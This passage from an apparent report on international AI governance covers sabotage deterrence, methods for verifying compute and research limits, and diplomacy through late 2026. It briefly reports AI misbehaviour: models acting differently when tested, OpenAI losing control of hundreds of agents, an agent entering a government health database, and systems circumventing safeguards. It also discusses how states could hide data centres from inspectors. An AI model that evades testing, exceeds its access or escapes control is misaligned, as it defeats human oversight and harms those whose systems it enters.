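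Iran's case also shows that an attack can disrupt monitoring, since inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium once the bombing began. The draft would gather chips at known sites, partly to make an attack even easier. A government would have to trust its rival a good deal before giving it a list of sites that could be used as targets.

### The threat of sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think such threats could restrain states without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes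 on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, no state would try. They argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

The idea doesn't require rivals to sign anything or trust each other, and it can deter cheating when punishment alone can't. In the earlier example, a cheater stood to gain 50 and lose 40, so cheating was worthwhile even if detection was certain. If rivals can also stop the project, a cheater who is caught in time loses the 40 and gains nothing, and a 56% chance of that is enough to deter cheating.

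A threat to attack a dangerous AI project is credible only if rivals can detect the project early and damage it seriously. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage. Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet, and a developer with backup copies of its model could repair the damage and resume. Rivals would also have to make clear which activities they would attack, or a government might provoke an attack without realising it.

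Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over the threat of sabotage, because a government threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A saboteur would have to strike before superintelligence existed, based on a guess about how close a rival was. It could strike too late to stop the rival, or too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Training runs also fail without sabotage, and a nervous government might blame an enemy for such a failure.

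Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest clear rules for escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what each side is doing, perhaps with inspections. These measures would make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, but they require much of the cooperation that it was supposed to replace. Without these measures, each government has a reason to bury its data centres, scatter its chips and finish before anyone notices.

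## Can one state check that another is keeping an AI agreement?

A treaty to slow AI, or a threat of sabotage, would work only if each government could find out what its rival was doing. Each would need to know where the rival's chips are, what they are computing, what the finished models can do and what the rival's researchers are working on.

All four matter, because a government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the chance of catching a careful cheat is 30%.

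Two reports describe most of the available methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon each method could be ready. Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how to combine the methods. Both assume that the cheater is a capable government, and Scher and Thiergart imagine one that would spend billions of dollars to avoid being caught.

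### Where the chips are

The easiest place to start counting chips is the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A registry like the one Belfield proposes could track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, where inspectors would install cameras to show whether anyone had moved it. Scher and Thiergart thought a registry and inspections could be running within a year if governments agreed to let inspectors in.

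A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, and a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take two to four years to develop. The method depends on protecting the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself, and they doubted that existing chips protect this key well enough against a government.

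Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

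### How large a secret project would be

A simple calculation shows what inspectors would be looking for. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would therefore need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts. The same sum gives the size of other runs:

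| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Probably, unless someone has hidden it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

A million unaccounted-for chips would be enough for more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Hidden sites work faster in the MIRI draft because it assumes that chips run at full speed, about two and a half times the rate used here.

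The last column relies on Koopmanschap and Barten, who put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller data centres use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets. One researcher tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

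Electricity records help too, because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, although cold stores and some factories do as well. The world also has somewhere between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. If inspectors screened 20,000 small sites with a method that wrongly flagged 1%, they would have 200 innocent sites to investigate.

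All this assumes that no government is trying to hide its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP fall within that range. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings only as a supplement to other methods, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so even a site too small for a large run by itself may matter.

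Better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker every year. At the threefold yearly improvement that the MIRI draft cites, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would need 29,000 ÷ 3ᵗ chips after t years:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same model | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.5 MW |

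The site would drop below 10 megawatts after about 15 months. Faster chips add to the problem because they fit the same work into a smaller building.

Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set a hard limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft's limit is the lowest, which leaves the widest margin for better algorithms, but a run needs only about 290 chips to exceed it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, so a single 290-chip run is too small for them. They also concede that no limit can hold back a given ability indefinitely. They think verification should be used to monitor the most advanced systems while society prepares its defences, which is close to what supporters of resilience want.

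### What the chips are computing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to find out what it does. One way is to account for its computing time, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. Larkfield, the imaginary company with 50,000 chips, has 5 million chip-days in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 2.9 million of them, or 58%. If inspectors could confirm that 90% of the chip-days went to permitted work, the remaining 500,000 would be far too few for such a run.

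But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use only 0.6% of Larkfield's chip-days, so inspectors whose accounts were accurate to within 1% could miss it. The Rokkasho plant has the same problem, because a bomb's worth of plutonium is smaller than the normal error in its accounts.

Inspectors can check the accounts by re-running some of the work. Larkfield would keep a log of each job, with the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick parts of the log at random, repeat the computation and see whether they got nearly the same result. If 20 of 1,000 entries were false, they would have to repeat about 109 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one false entry, according to the formula that nuclear inspectors use for containers.

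Re-running a job can show that it took place but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also measure how much power the chips drew and compare it with what the declared jobs should have needed. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to predict a job's power use accurately and recognise a log written to deceive.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method for the near term. They would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to check only the cables and network equipment, not the company's code.

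At the rate used above, a single group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP. The method therefore suits a high limit much better than a low one.

A limit on the first, long stage of training suits an older way of building models, and it would miss two other kinds of improvement. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of this consists of running the model, as a company does when it serves customers, so inspectors have trouble telling the two apart from outside. A finished model can also solve harder problems if it has more compute to work on each one. The MIRI draft does limit further training, to 10²³ FLOP, but 29 chips could do that much in 100 days.

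### What a model can do

An agreement might instead restrict dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would then have to test the model, after confirming that it was the one the company actually used. Chips with confidential computing could help, since they are designed to run only a program that both sides have approved and to keep everything else secret. Inspectors could test the model without seeing it or revealing their questions to the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic.

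The tests themselves are a bigger problem, because a model that fails to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be capable of it. Inspectors may have asked in the wrong way, or a little more training might bring the ability out. Some models also detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. So tests can currently show that a model is too dangerous to allow, but not that it is safe. This is a reason to keep limits on compute, even though compute is only a rough measure of danger.

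### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement on large-scale AI by itself, including whether anyone has a hidden data centre:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they have run | Hard to make secure, and old chips may need replacing | Limited versions exist, but strong ones need years of work |
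| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment | Needs years of work |
| Sensors beside the chips | Meters record power and other signals, and trusted computers re-run samples of the work | Imprecise | Needs years of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Fails if only a few loyal people know | Yes |
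| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Some people lie well | Yes |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Yes |

Features built into a chip give the clearest view, because they record which program the chip ran and on what data. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that the country under inspection may have designed or made. Even companies with no wish to deceive anyone find such features hard to secure. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. A flaw in the hardware may be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

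Taps and sensors avoid much of this because they are separate devices, which both sides can help design and then take apart. If a chip's record were false, its power use or its messages to other chips might not match the record. Sensors are less precise than a good chip record, so the two are more useful together than alone.

Inspectors can also learn about cheating from people, because someone has to alter the chips or move the equipment, and everyone who helps is a possible informant. Many people work on a frontier model: OpenAI credited 287 for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. But a small, carefully chosen group might keep a secret for years, and inspectors would then have to rely on evidence from chips and power meters. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will need to know about the cheating.

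Having several layers of verification can give a false sense of security, because they may all fail for the same reason. If whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants, the three layers that are ready now, each had an independent 20% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 49% of the time. All six layers would catch it 74% of the time on the same assumptions. But if a project employs only a few loyal people, the first three are all likely to fail, and their combined chance could be close to 20%. The technical layers would add the most because they can fail for different reasons.

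In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design a secure monitoring device for existing chips within two years, then make and install enough of them in about another year. Building equally strong protection into the chips themselves might take three to five years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the main international proposals still relied on technology not yet good enough for the purpose, including meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a company had trained a model. Governments that signed an agreement now would have to begin with inspectors, cameras, interviews and spies.

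### What researchers are working on

Limits on compute would become less effective if research on better algorithms continued, so the MIRI draft restricts that research too. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, in four groups: eight look for secret projects, twelve watch organisations that have declared themselves, five monitor declared chips, and three keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, aren't strictly checks but would make cheating less likely.

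Verification is difficult mainly because AI research can need very little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. At 1.4 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about as much power as a few electric ovens, and Scher knows of no way to find every such group in the world.

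But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI eventually need more chips. Inspectors could therefore use software to scan the code of every training run at monitored data centres and flag any method not known before the agreement. A secret discovery would then be of little use to a group without a large secret data centre.

To detect secret projects, Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most. He suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to an informant's whole family, which might matter more than money to someone from a dictatorship. Inside declared companies, he prefers automatic checks of code and of what people ask AI models to do. A company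 could also have permanent inspectors, like those who have worked at every American nuclear power station since 1978.

A ban might do much even if inspectors missed some violations, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 42 years to fit under a limit of 10²⁴, instead of a little over four. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and progress might slow by less than that, since those who continued could be among the best researchers.

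Automating AI research could undo much of this. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. If AI models learn to do the research themselves, it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits too, and he remains uncertain how easily governments could check such limits. His list supports fairly high confidence that a large company has stopped forbidden research, because hundreds of employees would know if it hadn't, but little confidence that a small, well-protected government team has stopped.

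Scher acknowledges that a repressive government could misuse some of these methods, as well as the other powers in the MIRI draft. The methods open to misuse include monitoring researchers' computers, reviewing their papers before publication and giving them lie-detector tests. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because of the risk of misuse, although a reliable detector would make interviews much more useful.

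### Secrets and military sites

Like the inspections in the MIRI draft, most of these checks could leak secrets, because an inspector who reads a company's code might remember a technique that saves months of work. A government that is behind in AI might even join an agreement for what its inspectors could learn.

Baker and colleagues propose to run the tests in a small data centre that both sides guard. The company would bring its secrets into the centre, and only a short answer would leave, such as whether a job matched its description. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers so that the company could not tamper with them, while the company controlled everything that left the building. AI models might eventually do the inspecting, because people could erase a model's memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues listed building a site that two rival governments would trust as an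 unsolved problem. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a spying device in the monitoring equipment, so experts from both would have to examine the designs and take some of the equipment apart.

Military sites make verification harder. Armed forces use AI for intelligence and weapons, and they will want to keep foreign inspectors away from some of their chips. An agreement that exempted military sites would let a state hide a forbidden project there, since one base could hold 29,000 chips. But a full inspection could reveal how a country plans to fight.

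A compromise might be to check only that a military site could not carry out a large training run. Inspectors would count the chips and check how they are connected, as in Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128, without finding out what work the site does. Even so, a rival would learn where to aim its missiles. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But both could have retaliated after an attack, and a country without nuclear weapons might give more weight to the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites.

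### Whether imperfect detection is enough

Researchers who have studied these methods don't expect them to catch every violation. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement's success will depend on whether inspectors can find hidden data centres, because otherwise "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, if they wanted one enough to open their data centres. They aim for checks that would make cheating at least a hundred times slower or more expensive, though they would also combine several weaker checks.

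A government that only wants to deter cheating can accept less reliable detection. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for deterrence was a 25% chance of detection, which inspectors might well reach for a project with tens of thousands of chips. That is not enough against a government that expects superintelligence to put it beyond punishment, because the others would have to find its project early enough to stop it. So people who agree about how well the methods work can still disagree about whether to sign, because they expect different gains from cheating.

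Inspectors will also find inconclusive evidence, such as a building with an unexplained electricity bill. Much like the MIRI draft, Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, from asking for an explanation to temporarily shutting down the suspicious chips. This protects an innocent country from being punished by mistake, but each step also gives more time to a country that is breaking the agreement.

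Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, tries to estimate how long a country that secretly broke a pause would take to catch up with the leader. In his scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both agree to pause. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. It would need more than six because most of its progress had come from learning what the leader was doing, and it would have less and less to learn once the leader stopped.

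But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in Gan's example their compute doubles every six months. After two years they have 16 times as much, and a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months. The leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond.

Suppose inspectors had a 5% chance of discovering a secret project in any one month. Over 12 months they would discover it 46% of the time, but over 5.7 months only about 25%. To get back to 46% in the shorter period, they would have to double their monthly chance to about 10%, which would cost more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. At the original cost, the agreement would last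 about 25 months if the countries also did safety research together and could verify it.

All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Gan presents his figures as an illustration, and they depend heavily on how fast compute grows. A limit on chip production, like the one the MIRI draft allows, would make these periods longer. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the harm a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. If governments also weighed that harm, they would give up on the agreement sooner.

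## What have governments agreed on AI so far, and what holds them back?

By early December 2026 governments had agreed to study the risks of AI, to test some models and to warn each other about serious accidents. None had accepted foreign inspectors in its AI data centres or a binding international limit on training.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. The declaration committed them to little beyond more research and meetings.

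At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. No other summit came as close to a rule that could stop a company from doing so. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its own promise to halt, and the summit's hosts had no means of holding it to the Seoul text.

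By then most governments had lost interest in restraint. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the change through several forums. France called the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. It ended with investments of more than €100 billion. US Vice President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. That June the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". India called the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

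President Trump's return to office explains part of this, but Kraus points out that France had changed its position earlier. It proposed European rules for general-purpose models in 2022, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing them in late 2023. In between, the French developer Mistral raised €105 million, which gave the government a promising company of its own and a reason to race. One of the company's co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral".

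The most practical result of the early summits was a set of national institutes that test models. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023, other countries followed, and in autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network of institutes. In 2025 Britain changed "Safety" in its institute's name to "Security". The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was newly tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institutes can publish their findings and advise their governments, but they mostly depend on developers to give them access. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its institute £100 million for two years, less than the major developers spend in a week.

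### The UN panel and the Security Council

The United Nations has two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise research for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Neither can make a company open its records or a state change its laws.

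The panel can at least react quickly. In September it published an account of the Hugging Face incident, and Aguirre (2026) reports the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling" in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The Center on International Cooperation found in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five speeches did.

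On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position. The United States could veto any binding resolution.

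Amodei told the Council to start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this went further than anything Washington was proposing. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons however a state makes them, so verification would be the hard part.

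Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's best-known attack, did not want tighter control of models. Its head, Clément Delangue, said that his staff had first tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese model. He thought the larger risk was that a few companies and countries would control AI.

### The Call for Control

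Two days before that meeting, Finland and Norway launched an appeal to companies and governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that capable AI systems have already circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and that AI must remain under human control. It makes three requests:

| Addressed to | What the Call asks for | What it leaves open |
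|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks | Who makes the testing mandatory, and what happens if a model fails |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise for every region | What counts as serious, and by when they should act |
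| UN member states | Build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds | Who sets the thresholds, and whether the institution could stop anyone |

Twenty-two leaders had signed the statement when the Finnish president's office published it on September 21. They represented 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Aguirre and some press reports put the number of countries at 22. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, had not signed, though the statement remained open to other leaders.

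The Call does not ask anyone to slow down. It sets no limit on training and does not mention chips, although one signatory, the Netherlands, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML. Its main request to companies, that they test models before release, would also have done little to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because that happened during OpenAI's own tests and a duty to test does not make the tests themselves safe.

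Its third request is the most ambitious. An institution that can verify claims and summon governments when a model becomes dangerous would do some of what Ho and colleagues proposed for their governance organisation. Governments would still have to decide what to do once they met, and the two governments with the most compute have not agreed to attend.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, welcomed the Call but wanted countries to act on their own. He wants each country to require companies to get a licence before they develop or release a model, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and keep companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. He also wants a halt to AI that improves itself. The 20 countries could start on most of this without American or Chinese consent, although a small country that shut out the leading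 models might hurt itself more than the developers.

### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but they went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced no signed framework on AI, The Next Web reports, and Trump described the subject as "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue.

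In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue between the two countries. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump sounded less interested, writing on the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping in Washington that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said AI must always remain under human control.

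Both governments then published what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese text called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026". Only the White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

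Both texts omit details that matter more than these differences. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what form a notification would take. A stolen model, an accidental hospital shutdown and a crash in share prices might all qualify, or none might.

The channel also depends on each government knowing what its own companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face intrusion. If the victim had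 been a Chinese company, the American government might have had nothing to report for most of that time, while Chinese officials tried to work out whether it was an attack.

### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the next round. According to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that Americans should have no illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ.

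Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. News reports describe no separate session of the Dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

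The clearest result came from a television interview, in which Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement issued after the talks. In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the armed forces.

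According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The two governments would have to decide which actions are "major" and whether a human who approves hundreds of targets suggested by a machine has really taken part in the decisions. The second question is why Jiang asked for a shared definition of human control.

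The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a large change, as he had rejected guardrails in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

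The United States and China were still competing. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, which Chinese developers had been renting, and China threatened countermeasures. Both governments were also recruiting partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 members.

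China presents its organisation as a way to share AI with poorer countries. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Some countries are trying to stay on good terms with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and also signed the Call. Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration and, days later, agreed to its own dialogue with China on AI safety. Countries like these could carry ideas between the two groups, but they have little compute to bargain with.

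### An American accord and a European law

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An outside auditor might have caught the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face incident, but could not have forced the company to stop testing.

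The accord also covers only American companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported it alongside the president's refusal to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety. That refusal came shortly after Trump had agreed to the incident channel and seven weeks before he announced joint guardrails. Chinese officials trying to judge whether an American promise would last had to weigh three different positions.

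The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

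Three per cent is about eleven days' sales, which might not deter a developer that expected a new model to put it far ahead. Losing the European market would hurt much more. None of the summits or UN bodies has a comparable power to refuse access to a market. The Commission has not had this power long enough to show how it will behave under pressure. The Trump administration has lobbied against the Act, Kraus reports, and has threatened tariffs over foreign rules it thinks harm American companies.

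The power is also limited to Europe. A company that the Commission barred from the European market could still train its model in Texas, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. The Act would therefore do little about the danger that Amodei and the employees' letter describe, in which a company uses an unreleased model to build a better one.

### Chatham House on the deadlock

In March 2026, before the summer's incidents, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, that talks had achieved little because the main players want different things, and that better-designed summits would not help. In their view, the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home whenever it chooses. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' training methods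 or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most other countries care more about getting AI than about restricting it.

American behaviour in Paris and at the Security Council fits this account. But the argument leaves out the main reason the United States might want a treaty, which is that American law cannot slow down a Chinese developer. If officials in Washington believed the race was dangerous, they would need China to accept limits and would have to offer some in return. So the deadlock depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is, and their view can change faster than the economic interests the paper describes.

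The explanation for China's position is also incomplete. American companies would be just as unwilling to show their weights to Chinese inspectors, so secrecy is an obstacle for both countries. Some agreements are still possible, because inspectors can count chips and check how they are connected without seeing the weights. China might still refuse such inspections, not to protect its companies' models but for fear of revealing where its data centres are or that it has fewer chips than its rivals suppose.

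Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They cite Chernobyl, which led to new nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to tougher standards for banks. Such a crisis could also produce bad rules, so they want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, giving the testing institutes emergency powers and building ways to shut models down quickly.

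The incidents of 2026 partly test this. Loss of control over an AI system is one of the paper's examples of a crisis, and in July OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents. Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. Governments responded within four months with the Call, a Security Council meeting, an incident channel and a voluntary accord. All four were new, but none requires a developer to wait.

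Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody died, the damage was small, and four months is a short time. After Chernobyl, states took five months to agree on reporting accidents and eight years to agree on a convention meant to prevent them, so by that standard the incident channel is roughly on schedule. But if defenders explain every weak response by saying the crisis was too small, no evidence could count against the theory, and it doesn't indicate how large a crisis would have to be to produce a strong response.

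The historical examples are also easier cases, because governments that tightened bank rules or promised to report reactor accidents did not have to give up a lead over a rival. A severe AI accident might speed up the race if each country concluded that it needed better AI to defend itself, or if one blamed another for an attack that nobody had ordered. People who expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable will also object that the first large crisis could leave no chance to make rules afterward.

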